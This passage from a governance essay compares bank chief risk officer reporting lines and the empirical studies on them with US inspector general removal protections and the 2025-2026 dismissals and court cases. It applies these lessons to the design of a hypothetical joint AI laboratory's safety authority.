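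For example, a CRO who reported only to the board might not hear about a takeover until the executives had spent three months negotiating it. By then a refusal would embarrass the chief executive and waste a lot of work, whereas a question in the first week would have caused very little disruption.

Some of this benefit is possible without a seat on the executive board. FINMA's circular gives risk staff unrestricted rights to information and requires the bank to consult them about new products and major transactions. These rights would also be useful under direct reporting, if the staff could enforce them before the bank committed itself.

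A seat on the top management team also helps a CRO less when bad news doesn't reach the executives. Wells Fargo and Credit Suisse both gave their CRO such a seat, yet people lower down in both banks knew more about the problems than the CRO did. Changing who the CRO reported to would have done little to fix this. Wells Fargo needed divisional risk officers who answered to the CRO, and Credit Suisse needed risk staff who expected to get into more trouble for staying quiet than for upsetting a client.

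The joint laboratory could let the head of the safety authority attend the director-general's management meetings without a vote and receive the papers in advance, while the council decided on the head's pay, appraisal and removal. Safety staff who worked alongside each research team would answer to the head of the authority, not to the team's leader. The head might still come to share the executives' enthusiasm for a launch after planning it with them for a year.

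## Whether the risk officer's reporting line changed how banks fared

Studying only failures such as Credit Suisse's can't show whether a reporting line usually helps, because it leaves out banks that had the same line and did well. Researchers have therefore compared larger numbers of US banks. Most of them measured whether a bank had a chief risk officer (CRO) at all, or how much standing the CRO had. Only one study measured whom the CRO reported to and linked that to the bank's results.

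### Shareholders' losses in the financial crisis

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compares US banks' governance in 2006 with their share performance from July 2007 to December 2008. It uses basic information on 372 banks, but has details of the chief risk officer's reporting line for only 85, most of them fairly large. Shareholders in the average bank of these 85 lost 26%.

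Banks whose chief risk officer (CRO) reported directly to the board had returns about 24 percentage points higher than the rest, after allowing for size, capital, lending, board composition and other differences. Banks whose CRO reported to the chief executive had returns about 28 points lower. Shareholders in an otherwise average bank would have lost about 2% if its CRO reported to the board and about 54% if the CRO reported to the chief executive. Return on equity showed the same pattern, and the result held when Aebi and colleagues allowed for how each bank had fared in the crisis of 1998.

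However, the CRO reported to the board at only seven of the 85 banks, and to the chief executive at only six. Many of the other 72 probably had just a head of risk who reported to the finance chief, which Aebi and colleagues describe as the usual arrangement before the crisis. In a group of seven, one bank whose shares did 70 percentage points better for an unrelated reason would raise the average by 10 points. Differences that large were not rare. Among the 372 banks, the best quarter lost less than 11% and the worst quarter lost more than 65%.

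The 52-point difference also seems too large to come from the reporting line alone. The banks whose CRO reported to the board probably differed in other ways too. For example, their directors may already have worried about risk, and would then have steered the bank away from bad mortgages whoever the CRO reported to.

The governance data come from before the crisis, so the losses can't have caused the reporting lines. But Aebi and colleagues couldn't rule out hidden differences between the banks. Economists often address this problem with an instrument, something that affects the reporting line but has no other influence on the bank's performance. Aebi and colleagues write that no valid instrument existed. Kirschenmann (2011), who discussed the study at a conference in Helsinki, asked whether banks that take more risk are more or less likely to have good risk governance. She warned that the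 results would be biased if the study's controls captured risk-taking poorly.

The study also has no separate category for a CRO who reports to both the board and the chief executive, so it can't show whether also reporting to the chief executive weakens the benefit of reporting to the board. Aebi and colleagues nevertheless recommend putting the CRO and the chief executive on the same level, ideally with both reporting to the board. That goes further than the Federal Reserve's rule, under which the CRO still reports to the chief executive.

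Two of their other findings bear on the choice between direct and dual reporting. A CRO's seat on the executive board made no clear difference to returns, which weakens the argument that dual reporting is better because it gives the CRO such a seat. Having a board risk committee was associated with worse returns unless the committee met often. They estimate that banks with a committee did better than banks without one only if the committee met at least seven times a year, and the average was about four.

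### A CRO's rank and pay

A CRO who reports to the board may still have little influence over the traders. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tried to measure the strength of the whole risk function at 72 large US banking groups, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. They scored each group for every year from 1994 to 2009.

The score combines six items. Four concern the CRO: whether the bank has one, whether the CRO is an executive officer, whether the CRO is among the five best-paid executives, and how the CRO's pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two concern the board committee responsible for risk: whether at least one independent member has worked in banking or finance, and whether the committee meets more often than average. Principal component analysis turns the six into one number, giving the most weight to items that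 tend to rise and fall together.

Ellul and Yerramilli compared these scores with each bank's tail risk, which they define as the average loss on its shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher before the crisis had about 11% less tail risk in 2007 and 2008. From 1995 to 2010, the reduction was between 5% and 13%, depending on the method. The average loss on those worst days was 4.7%, so a score one standard deviation higher would bring it down to between 4.1% and 4.4%. This effect is much smaller and more plausible than the one Aebi and colleagues found for reporting lines.

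The 13% estimate comes from comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes permanent differences between banks, such as a cautious culture. But this result seems fragile. Ellul and Yerramilli's *Internet Appendix* (2012) repeats the comparison with a score whose weights stay fixed instead of changing each year, and the link with tail risk is then too weak to distinguish from chance.

Culture may also explain part of the link. Banks whose shares fell most on their worst days during the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions in later years, and they did not strengthen them more than other banks did. This suggests that some banks consistently prefer more risk and weaker risk officers. To address this problem, Ellul and Yerramilli used as an instrument how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000, and they still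 found a link between stronger risk functions and lower tail risk. But banks of similar size often share regulators and lines of business, so improvements at a bank's peers may have coincided with other changes that made the bank safer. Ellul and Yerramilli believe that strong risk functions restrain risk-taking and that changes in a bank's appetite for risk affect both its risk function and the risks it takes.

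The score measures a CRO's standing and captures almost nothing about the reporting line. A CRO whom the chief executive hired, paid and could dismiss would still score well with a high enough rank and salary. High pay may show that the bank takes the CRO seriously, but it also gives the CRO more to lose by objecting, and a chief executive who sets that pay may be rewarding agreement.

In an earlier draft, Ellul and Yerramilli recorded whether a bank's main management-level risk committee reported to the board. They left this out of the main score because they found no information on it for more than a quarter of their observations. The appendix adds it to an alternative score, whose link with tail risk also disappears when each bank is compared with itself over time. The fixed-weight score, which omits the reporting line, did no better, so this result isn't evidence against having the committee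 report to the board.

Ellul and Yerramilli cite a 2009 study by Keys and co-authors that looked at bad loans instead of share prices. It found that mortgages defaulted less often at lenders whose risk managers received a larger share of the top five executives' pay. This too concerns the risk manager's standing rather than the reporting line, and careful lenders may pay their risk managers more.

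### More risk after a CRO arrives

Appointing a CRO may even lead a bank to take more risk. In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) studied banks' use of derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a borrower's ability to pay. Their data cover the 157 largest US banks from 1995 to 2010, according to Ncontracts' *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail* (2017). Many banks appointed CROs in this period, and their holdings of new and untested derivatives then rose sharply.

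One of the two reasons Pernell and colleagues suggest is that the risk experts had an agenda of their own, to maximise risk-adjusted returns, meaning the profit earned for each unit of risk. If one investment earns 4 with a risk of 2 and another earns 9 with a risk of 3, a CRO with this goal prefers the second, because it earns more per unit of risk, even though it is more dangerous. The American Sociological Association quotes Pernell as saying that CROs also reduced the financial cushions that banks had kept as a margin for error, reasoning that these didn't serve shareholders.

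These CROs shared management's outlook, as co-opted officers do, but nobody had to win them over. According to an account of the research published by the University of Toronto, risk experts were already inclined to favour derivatives by the time they became CROs. Protecting them from dismissal would have made little difference. The power to appoint them mattered more, but a board that shared management's enthusiasm for profit would probably have picked the same people.

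The other reason is what Pernell and colleagues call organisational licensing. Once a bank had a CRO, the managers of its trading desks restrained themselves less, apparently because they thought someone else was now dealing with risk. Suppose traders consider 100 dangerous trades a year and their managers stop 60, so 40 go ahead. After the bank appoints a CRO, the managers stop only 30. The CRO reviews the other 70 and stops 40%, or 28. The bank now makes 42 dangerous trades, two more than before.

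The same could happen in the invented joint laboratory, where research teams might run fewer safety tests once a separate authority existed to run them. Giving the authority a stronger reporting line wouldn't prevent this and might even make it worse, because teams would find it easier to leave safety to an authority that looks powerful. The laboratory would do better to keep the teams responsible for their own tests and have the authority check the results.

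The link between CROs and derivatives has other possible explanations. A bank that plans to trade more derivatives has good reason to hire a CRO first, and Ellul and Yerramilli found stronger risk functions at banks with larger derivatives businesses. Outside pressure could also have led banks both to hire CROs and to trade more derivatives. *The Rise of Risky Derivatives* (Dobbin 2016), an earlier paper on the same puzzle, stresses the effects of other powerful groups, and its subtitle names chief executives and fund managers alongside CROs. Derivatives can also protect a bank against losses, so larger holdings do not prove greater danger.

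### When the law required a CRO

A law that forces banks to appoint a chief risk officer (CRO) should give a fairer test, because the banks don't choose whether to have one. After the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, US banking groups with at least $10 billion in assets needed a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion also had to appoint a CRO under the Federal Reserve's dual-reporting rule. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) used these requirements to study 94 banks between 2005 and 2015 in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*.

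The studies used two methods. Difference-in-differences compares the change in risk at banks that the law forced to act with the change over the same period at banks that already complied. Regression discontinuity compares banks just above a size threshold with banks just below it, which should be similar except that the law applies only to the larger ones.

Their main measure of risk was volatility, meaning how much a bank's share price moves from day to day. These are the simple averages for the CRO requirement:

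| Banks with at least $50 billion in assets | Volatility before | Volatility after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 that already had a CRO in 2010 | 3.2% | 1.7% | −1.5 points |
| 4 that had to appoint one | 2.5% | 1.3% | −1.2 points |

Volatility fell in both groups, but by 0.3 points less at the banks that had to appoint a CRO. After Balasubramanyan and colleagues allowed for other differences between the banks, this gap grew to 0.4 points and became statistically significant. The gap, which would imply that appointing a CRO made a bank riskier, disappeared when the researchers left out 2008 and 2009. Banks that already had a CRO had seen larger increases in volatility during the crisis, so their volatility had further to fall afterwards. The method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the law, and during the crisis they clearly didn't.

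Balasubramanyan and colleagues conclude that neither a risk committee nor a chief risk officer (CRO) had a causal effect on risk. The evidence on CROs is very limited because it comes from only four banks. The researchers didn't attempt a regression discontinuity because only three usable banks were close enough to the $50 billion threshold. The study could have missed even a fairly large benefit.

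The evidence on risk committees is stronger because the law forced 14 banks to create one, and 38 others served as the comparison. The study again found no effect on volatility. In some versions of the test, the estimated probability that a bank would default within a year fell by about 0.2 percentage points more at the banks forced to act, which hints at a benefit. This would be a sizeable improvement, since the average probability was 0.6%. Balasubramanyan and colleagues give it little weight, partly because it didn't show up in the regression discontinuity.

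The timing also weakens the test for CROs. The Act didn't mention them. The Federal Reserve proposed requiring them in December 2011, and the rule took effect in January 2015. A bank that appointed a CRO in early 2011 had no rule to obey yet, and the data end after the rule's first year in force.

The study provides even less evidence about dual reporting. Balasubramanyan and colleagues couldn't observe whether a CRO reported to both the chief executive and the risk committee, so they counted any executive with "risk" in their title as a CRO. Better data would not have solved the problem, because the rule required dual reporting at all 23 of these banks. If dual reporting made them all safer, the benefit would cancel out when the two groups were compared. It could be hidden in the general fall in risk after 2010, along with the effects of stress tests, other reforms and the end of the crisis.

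The average bank did use the word "risk" more often in its filings, about 170 times in 2005 and 322 times in 2015. One explanation Balasubramanyan and colleagues offer for their results is that banks appointed the required officer without giving that person any power.

### The post, the standing and the line

These results conflict less than they seem to, because a bank can create the post of CRO without giving its holder any authority. The post alone evidently isn't enough, since all the banks that Ellul and Yerramilli studied had a CRO or an equivalent by 2008, up from 40% in 1994, and they still fared very differently in the crisis. The results also differ partly because Ellul and Yerramilli counted a chief credit officer with bank-wide responsibilities as a CRO, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues did not.

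The evidence that an active board matters is better. Aebi and colleagues found higher returns at banks whose risk committees met often. Ellul and Yerramilli separated the chief risk officer's relative pay from the quality of the risk committee, and found that lower tail risk during the crisis was associated mainly with the committee's quality. Within individual banks over time, though, neither measure was clearly linked to tail risk on its own.

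Frequent meetings were associated with better results while compulsory risk committees made little difference, perhaps because a law can require a committee more easily than it can make directors care about its work. Committees that firms set up by choice may also do little. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Hines and Peters of financial institutions that voluntarily formed one between 1994 and 2008, which concluded that the effect was largely symbolic. Frequent meetings don't guarantee good results either, as the failure of Silicon Valley Bank showed.

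The evidence on the reporting line itself rests on the 13 banks in the study by Aebi and colleagues. Their result is what theory would suggest, since a chief executive usually has more to gain than the board from playing down a risk. It is a reason to prefer a line to the board when other considerations are evenly balanced, but it isn't strong enough to settle the choice between direct and dual reporting, or to outweigh a serious worry that a CRO outside management would hear about problems too late.

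None of these studies isolates the effect of the power to dismiss the CRO or set the CRO's pay, which may matter more than the formal reporting line, and none has data from after 2015. If planned changes to US rules go ahead and the OCC stops requiring about 30 banks to have their boards approve a CRO's removal, researchers could check whether CROs at those banks start to leave more often after disputes. Banks that were always too small for the requirement might be a suitable comparison group. The eight banks still covered would be a poor one because they are so much larger.

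### What bank returns miss

Share returns are only an indirect sign of whether a chief risk officer (CRO) resists management. Suppose a CRO persuades a bank in 2005 not to buy mortgage securities. Its rivals earn more for the next two years, and its shares lag behind theirs. In 2008 the rivals lose heavily and the bank doesn't. The CRO was equally independent throughout, but that independence would appear to hurt the bank in a study that ended in 2006 and help it in a study of 2008.

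The data show signs of this pattern. Among the 372 banks, those with the best returns before the crisis tended to do worse during it, and Aebi and colleagues warn that the governance they recommend may reduce performance in normal times. Ellul and Yerramilli found that stronger risk functions were associated with higher share returns in 2007 and 2008 but not in other years. If the housing market had held up a little longer, CROs who reported to the board might have seemed to cost banks money without helping them.

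A bank's results also don't show who deserves the credit or the blame. A bank with a cautious chief executive may come through a crisis well even if its CRO never objected to anything, while another bank may fail after its CRO objected repeatedly and was overruled each time. The first CRO would look like the better overseer if judged by returns.

What benefits shareholders may not make a bank safer. Aebi and colleagues cite Erkens and co-authors, who found that financial firms with more independent boards raised more new capital during the crisis. The new capital protected creditors at the expense of existing shareholders, whose returns suffered. An independent board could therefore act prudently and look worse when judged by shareholder returns. Tail risk is a better measure because it concerns large losses, but a bank's worst days on the stock market may reflect general panic as much as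 its own decisions.

A record of disputes would be more useful. It would show how often traders asked for an exception to a limit, how often the CRO refused, who overruled the refusal, and what happened to the CRO's pay and job in the following year. Researchers could then compare CROs who had objected equally often under different reporting lines. The joint laboratory could keep such a record from its first day. Ideally, the laboratory would have too few accidents to judge its safety authority by, but it might easily have 50 disagreements a year.

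## US inspectors general and limits on dismissal

None of the bank rules limits the grounds for dismissing a chief risk officer. US law does restrict the dismissal of inspectors general (IGs), who audit and investigate government agencies from the inside. Most can be dismissed for any reason if Congress gets a detailed explanation 30 days in advance, but one has a seven-year term and can be removed only for cause. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen IGs without giving Congress notice or an explanation. A judge found that this obviously broke the law but did not reinstate them.

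### An auditor the agency head can't stop

Congress passed the Inspector General Act in 1978, while trying to restore public trust after Watergate. Agencies across the government opposed the idea at first, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General* (2007), but by 2007 there were more than 60 inspector general offices.

The act, now part of *Title 5* of the U.S. Code, requires IGs to keep both the head of their agency and Congress informed about problems. An IG answers only to the head of the agency or, if the head delegates the task, to the second in command. An official who bought software that the IG suspects doesn't work, for example, has no authority over the IG. The head and the second in command have "general supervision" of the IG, but they may not stop the IG from starting or completing an audit or from issuing a subpoena for documents. If the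 IG reports an especially serious problem, the head must send the report to Congress within seven days and may add comments.

The act also sets the salary of presidentially appointed IGs by a formula and bans cash bonuses, so a department head can't use pay to punish an IG the way a bank's chief executive might cut a risk officer's bonus. IGs choose their own senior auditors and investigators and get legal advice from a lawyer who works for them or another IG. They still depend on Congress for money and on the agency's staff for files.

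The ban on blocking audits has exceptions for secret work. The defense secretary can stop audits by the IGs of four intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, after deciding that vital national security interests require it. The secretary must explain the decision to Congress within seven days, and the IG may send Congress comments on the explanation. A joint AI laboratory would probably face pressure for a similar exception, since its member states might treat its most capable models as secrets. Those models also most need checking, so the exception could cover most of the safety authority's work.

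Only the president can dismiss an IG whom the president appointed, and the act doesn't specify grounds for dismissal. A department head who wants to remove such an IG therefore has to persuade the president, which is harder than dismissing the IG directly but may not be very hard if an audit embarrasses them both.

### Notice, then reasons

The 1978 act required the president to tell Congress why he had removed an IG but set no deadline. On his first day in office in January 1981, President Reagan removed all 15 IGs then serving, including acting ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2025). He later renominated five of them. Representative L. H. Fountain, who chaired a hearing on the removals, thought the worst damage came from the perception that IGs were ordinary political appointees who could expect to leave with each administration. For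 more than four decades afterwards, new presidents left IGs in place, although no law required it.

Before passing the Inspector General Reform Act of 2008, Congress considered giving inspectors general a seven-year term and allowing removal only for cause. It settled for requiring the president to give 30 days' notice before removing one. In that time Congress can find out which investigations are under way and object publicly, but it can't veto the removal. The rule may still deter dismissals by making them more embarrassing.

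Between 2008 and 2024, presidents moved to remove at least four IGs: one under Barack Obama, two under Donald Trump and one under Joe Biden. In the 2020 cases, Trump gave no reason beyond a loss of confidence, according to Law&Crime's *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law*. Congress responded in 2022 by requiring presidents to give a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons". If anyone has investigated the IG over a matter related to the removal, the president must also name the investigators and pass on any findings. The president generally can't put an IG on leave during the notice period unless the IG's presence poses a threat.

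Biden was the first president to test the new wording, when he told Congress in March 2024 that he would remove Martin Dickman, the IG of the Railroad Retirement Board. Biden's letter described a misconduct investigation and was more informative than earlier removal letters, but Senator Chuck Grassley still thought it inadequate. The law gave Grassley no way to have the letter rejected, so in effect the president decided whether his own explanation was good enough.

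The 2022 changes also dealt with acting IGs, who fill in while a post is vacant. In May 2020 Trump had replaced the acting IG at the Department of Transportation with Howard Elliott, who was also running the department's pipeline safety agency. Since 2022 the job has gone by default to a deputy, whom the departing IG can designate in advance. The president can choose someone else only from the staff of IG offices, and must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. An acting IG who takes over after a removal has 15 days to tell Congress what the office was working on. These rules make it harder to end an investigation quietly, but the president can still pick the most agreeable candidate from across the government's IG offices.

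### Removal by a board

The weakest arrangement applies to the IGs of more than 30 smaller agencies and public corporations. Under a separate section of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, the head of the body, rather than the president, appoints the IG and can dismiss them after giving Congress the same notice and reasons. The director of the Peace Corps, for example, hires, supervises and can dismiss the person who audits the director's work.

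Where a board or commission heads the agency, two-thirds of its members must agree in writing to remove the IG. On a five-member commission that means four votes, one more than a simple majority. How well this rule protects the IG depends on whether the board itself manages the agency. For this purpose, the National Science Board is the head of the National Science Foundation, so the foundation's IG reports to the board rather than the director, much as a company's auditor reports to an audit committee. At the Securities and Exchange Commission, the commissioners make the agency's main decisions themselves, so the IG depends on the people the IG audits.

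The Postal Service's IG has the strongest protection against dismissal. Nine Governors, appointed by the president with the Senate's consent, oversee the postmaster general, the service's chief executive. *Title 39* of the U.S. Code gives the IG a seven-year term and allows removal only for cause, with the written agreement of at least seven Governors. Since 2022, removal has also required the agreement of three members of the Postal Regulatory Commission, the service's outside regulator.

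| | President's appointee | Agency head's appointee | Board's appointee | Postal Service IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | President, with the Senate's consent | Agency head | Board | A majority of the Governors and a majority of the regulatory commissioners |
| Fixed term | None | None | None | Seven years |
| Who can dismiss | President | Agency head | Two-thirds of the board | At least seven Governors and three commissioners |
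| Grounds | Any | Any | Any | Cause only |
| Notice to Congress | 30 days, with detailed reasons | 30 days, with detailed reasons | 30 days, with detailed reasons | 30 days, with detailed reasons |

The Postal Service rule states the required votes as fixed numbers, so if only six Governors are in office, nobody can remove the IG, even if all six agree. A required fraction of the board is easier to get around, because whoever controls the membership can sometimes remove dissenters and leave a smaller board that agrees.

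Even the Postal Service's IG is not fully independent. The statute doesn't forbid a second term, so an IG nearing the end of the first may want to please the Governors and commissioners. The Governors can also stop an audit that needs sensitive information, for example about undercover operations. They must give their reasons in writing, and the IG must send a copy to Congress within 30 days.

### Dismissal by email

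On 24 January 2025, the fifth day of Trump's second term, the White House personnel office sent inspectors general (IGs) a two-sentence email dismissing them because of "changing priorities". Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025) puts the number of IGs dismissed at 17. Mike Ware, one of those dismissed and the chair of the IGs' joint council, replied that the action wasn't legally sufficient.

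The heads of the agencies then cut off the IGs' access to devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. The agency heads had no legal power to dismiss these IGs, but cutting off their access made a legally doubtful dismissal effective within hours or days, because even an IG who believed the email was void had no practical way to keep working.

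The White House called the dismissed IGs "rogue, partisan bureaucrats". If that was true of any of them, the president could lawfully have removed that person within about a month by explaining the case to Congress. A general accusation against all of them doesn't specify what each one did wrong, and it leaves open the possibility that an investigation was the real reason. The senior Democrats on the House's committees wrote to express "grave concern", but the act provides no penalty for a president who ignores it.

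### The court's answer

Eight of the IGs sued in February 2025, in a case named after Robert Storch of the Department of Defense. They asked the court to declare the dismissals ineffective, order the government to let them work, and award back pay. Judge Ana Reyes ruled on 24 September, eight months after the dismissal email. She wrote that it was "obvious" that Trump had violated the act and that the IGs "deserved better from their government", but she refused to reinstate them.

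To get an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, a person must usually show irreparable harm, meaning harm that money can't later make good. The judge reasoned that if Trump had followed the law, he would have sent Congress a letter, waited 30 days and dismissed the same people. The IGs had therefore lost 30 days in office, which she didn't consider irreparable. If she reinstated them, he could send the letter and remove them a month later.

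The reasoning accounts well for the IGs' personal losses but gives little weight to Congress's lost chance to ask questions before the investigations changed hands. The notice period exists largely for Congress's benefit, so measuring the harm by the month an IG lost makes the breach look smaller than it was.

The IGs' weak protection from dismissal also limited their remedy. The judge couldn't have assumed that a lawful dismissal was a month away if the law had promised the IGs a seven-year term and removal only for cause. But stronger protection didn't secure a lasting return to work in 2025 either. District courts reinstated Gwynne Wilcox of the National Labor Relations Board and Rebecca Slaughter of the Federal Trade Commission, whom the law protected from dismissal without cause. The Supreme Court suspended both orders while the cases continued.

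The IGs' case was still in the district court in July 2026, and its docket to 20 July shows no appeal. Judge Reyes had paused the case until the Supreme Court decided Slaughter's case. Two weeks after that decision, the two sides filed a joint report on how to proceed, and the judge set dates in August for preparing motions for summary judgment, in which each side asks to win without a trial. She had called the breach obvious but hadn't given a final judgment on the IGs' claims, and she hadn't yet decided on back pay or on whether the act's limits are constitutional.

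On a hypothetical salary of $200,000, back pay for the missing 30 days would be about $16,000 for each IG. If the court accepts that the dismissals never took effect, each IG could claim pay until a lawful removal, which would come to about $367,000 by late November 2026. Either sum would compensate the IGs, but it might not deter a president who wanted to stop a particular audit, because taxpayers would pay it and the posts would still be vacant.

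### The case for letting the president dismiss

Supporters of presidential removal argue that it makes officials accountable to voters. The Constitution gives the executive power to one elected president, whom voters can hold responsible for the government only if the officials who use that power must follow the president or leave. Caruso (2026) argued in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* that job protection had produced officials who could set policy and bring enforcement actions "with no meaningful check on their power".

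America First Legal, a conservative group, applied the argument to IGs in a brief for Eric Soskin, a former Transportation IG who supported the government in the Storch case. The group argued that presidents can normally remove their appointees at will and that the exceptions don't cover IGs. It also argued that the work of IGs can continue under appointees whom the president has selected or kept, and who remain accountable to the public through the president.

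IGs can misuse their power to direct investigators and issue subpoenas. A careless or partisan IG whom nobody could remove could damage innocent people's careers for years. Newhouse (2026), in *Who watches the watchdogs?*, reported that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, had found flaws in the system for overseeing IGs.

But the accountability argument is much weaker against the notice rule than against a rule that requires cause for removal. A president who follows the notice rule can still dismiss any IG after a month, and the required explanation helps voters judge whether the dismissal was justified. An IG also cannot set agency policy, and the office produces information that voters need to hold a president responsible for the government's performance. In her dissent in Slaughter's case, Justice Sonia Sotomayor also disputed the constitutional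 premise, pointing out that no clause of the Constitution specifically mentions removal and that early writers disagreed about it.

### What is left after Trump v. Slaughter

The Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling makes it harder to give IGs stronger protection from dismissal, but it doesn't settle whether their existing protection can stand. The majority held that the president must be able to remove at will anyone who wields executive power, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains. The Federal Trade Commission wields that power because it makes binding regulations, decides cases and sues companies. An IG does none of these things as a regulator would, but can issue subpoenas to private contractors, so a court might reasonably find that IGs wield executive power or that they don't.

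It also matters whether IGs are inferior officers, meaning officials with limited authority who work under a superior below the president, as an IG works under a department head. The Court had previously allowed Congress to protect some inferior officers with narrow duties, and it didn't explicitly address them in Slaughter. The Congressional Research Service thinks the ruling raises the question of whether Congress can impose even procedural limits on removing an inferior officer appointed by a department head or court. If Congress can't, the notice rule for presidential appointees would be hard to defend, since the Constitution ties them more closely to the president.

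The ruling could weaken the two-thirds requirement without striking it down. At the Federal Trade Commission, two-thirds of the commissioners must agree to remove the IG. The president can now dismiss the commissioners at will, and so could replace them with people willing to remove the IG.

The Postal Service's IG is better protected against this tactic because the president would need seven willing Governors in office, and the Senate must confirm each new one. Dismissing reluctant Governors would at first make the IG harder to remove. However, the Governors' protection from dismissal is now less secure, and the president might also claim the power to remove the IG directly. No court has yet ruled on these points.

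On the same day as Slaughter, the Court protected Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, whom Trump had dismissed for an alleged cause. It upheld the governors' protection because of the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition". *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes the ruling as narrow and based on the administration's failure to let Cook argue her case. Like the IGs, Cook had lost a procedural right. But a procedure protects an overseer much better when it leads to a decision that could go in the overseer's favour. A hearing might have shown that there was no good cause to dismiss Cook, whereas 30 days' notice couldn't have saved an IG whom the president was free to dismiss anyway.

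Lower courts have so far been reluctant to extend the president's removal power to every official. In October 2026, District Judge Furman considered the dismissal of Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor (*Comey v. United States Department of Justice*, 2026). The attorney general appoints such prosecutors, and civil service law allows them to be removed only for cause, after notice and a chance to reply. Furman rejected the argument that these limits usurp presidential power (Wagner, 2026, *Judge: ‘Article II’ firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*). In December, another judge allowed an immigration judge's challenge to dismissal to proceed (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*).

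These rulings may help IGs appointed by agency heads more than those appointed by the president, and higher courts could still reverse the rulings. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that the language in Slaughter was broad enough to give the president direct control over virtually all federal employees.

### Replacements, vacancies and fewer reports

The first replacements included people with close ties to the agencies they would audit. The Senate confirmed Cheryl Mason as IG of the Department of Veterans Affairs although she had been a senior adviser to its secretary. The statute requires the president to choose IGs without regard to politics and solely for their integrity and ability. Mason may meet that standard, but an IG who recently worked for the secretary may find it hard to judge the secretary's decisions as an outsider would, and limits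 on dismissal also protect IGs with such ties.

Acting IGs are even more exposed, because they lead an office without the Senate's approval. By September 2025 Trump had replaced the acting heads of three IG offices. One was René Rocque at the Department of Education, who had told Congress that officials were obstructing an investigation into the effects of the department's layoffs. A June 2026 report found that the layoffs had hindered work that Congress requires. Newhouse (2026), in *Education Department layoffs hindered congressionally mandated activities, inspector general reports*, wrote that one acting leader seemed to have lost the post over the investigation. Replacing Rocque didn't suppress the finding for good, perhaps because the career staff carried on with the work. But the finding came at least nine months after Rocque's warning, when the layoffs would have been harder to reverse.

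Some posts have gone without a confirmed IG for longer than the law allows. GAO's *Violation of the Time Limit Imposed by the Federal Vacancies Reform Act* reported on 17 September 2026 that the Education Department had breached the limit on temporary service in its IG post, and GAO reported a similar breach at the Department of Commerce the same day. An acting IG who hopes to stay, or to get the permanent post, has a reason to be careful about criticizing the administration, so a long vacancy suits an administration that dislikes scrutiny.

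IG offices have also become smaller and less productive. The average office in a Cabinet department has shrunk by 19% since the end of 2024, according to a study by the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service, described in *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval* (Newhouse, 2026). An office that loses a fifth of its staff would probably publish less even if nobody were intimidated, so the drop in output isn't proof of intimidation. *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* (Katz and Alms, 2026), an investigation, describes more direct signs of interference, such as cancelled reports and deleted web pages.

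Not everyone in the profession agrees that it is in decline. *Despite firings, acting IG says it's "the best time…"* (Newhouse, 2026) quotes an acting IG who welcomed the administration's interest in fraud. More support for fraud cases may well be good for the public, but an IG and an administration can usually agree to fight fraud against the government. Independence matters more when an IG investigates the administration's own policies, and enthusiasm for fraud cases is little evidence of how those investigations are going.

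In 2025 the administration also withheld funds from the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency, which coordinates IGs across the government. This put pressure on all the IG offices at once, but because no one was dismissed, the rules requiring notice and reasons for a dismissal did not apply.

### An authority above both

The Inspector General Act protects inspectors general (IGs) from the heads of their agencies much better than from the president. A department head can't legally dismiss a presidentially appointed IG, stop most audits or cut the IG's pay. The president can dismiss the IG for any reason and chooses both the successor and the department head. This works fairly well when the president doesn't mind learning that a department is wasting money, but badly when the department is carrying out the president's own policy.

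The earlier inequality gives a rough idea of the difference. Suppose again that an overseer values objecting at 30, would lose 100 by being dismissed, and gives up other rewards worth 10 by objecting. Suppose also that the department head's powers stay the same. If the president has no stake in the audit, the chance of dismissal might be 5%, so the expected loss from objecting is 15 and the IG speaks. If the audit concerns the president's favourite programme, the chance might be 40% and the expected loss 50, so the IG keeps quiet.

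In the invented joint laboratory, the council would be in the president's position. A rule that only the council may dismiss the safety authority's head would protect the head from a director-general who resented a halted training run, but it would do little if most of the member states wanted the run to continue. The founding treaty could therefore limit the council too, by allowing removal only for cause and only with the votes of, say, nine of the 12 states. Requiring a fixed number of votes would stop a smaller group from removing the head while other states' seats were empty. The US constitutional argument needn't prevent this, since no elected president heads an international laboratory.

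The treaty would also need to settle what happens between a dismissal and a ruling on it. The dismissed IGs waited eight months for a ruling on reinstatement, long enough for the laboratory to complete four eight-week training runs. The safer default is for the head to stay in office, with full access to the building and the computer systems, until an independent tribunal confirms the cause. The director-general's staff would then have no authority to cancel the head's pass or close the head's account because of an email alone.

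This default would sometimes protect a head who shouldn't keep access to the laboratory while the case is decided, such as one who had leaked a model's secrets or taken a bribe. The council could suspend such a head on full pay, and a deputy the head had named in advance would take over all the powers of the post, including the power to halt a run. The suspension would end automatically if the tribunal hadn't ruled within 14 days.

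## The UN's oversight office, with a fixed term and two reporting lines

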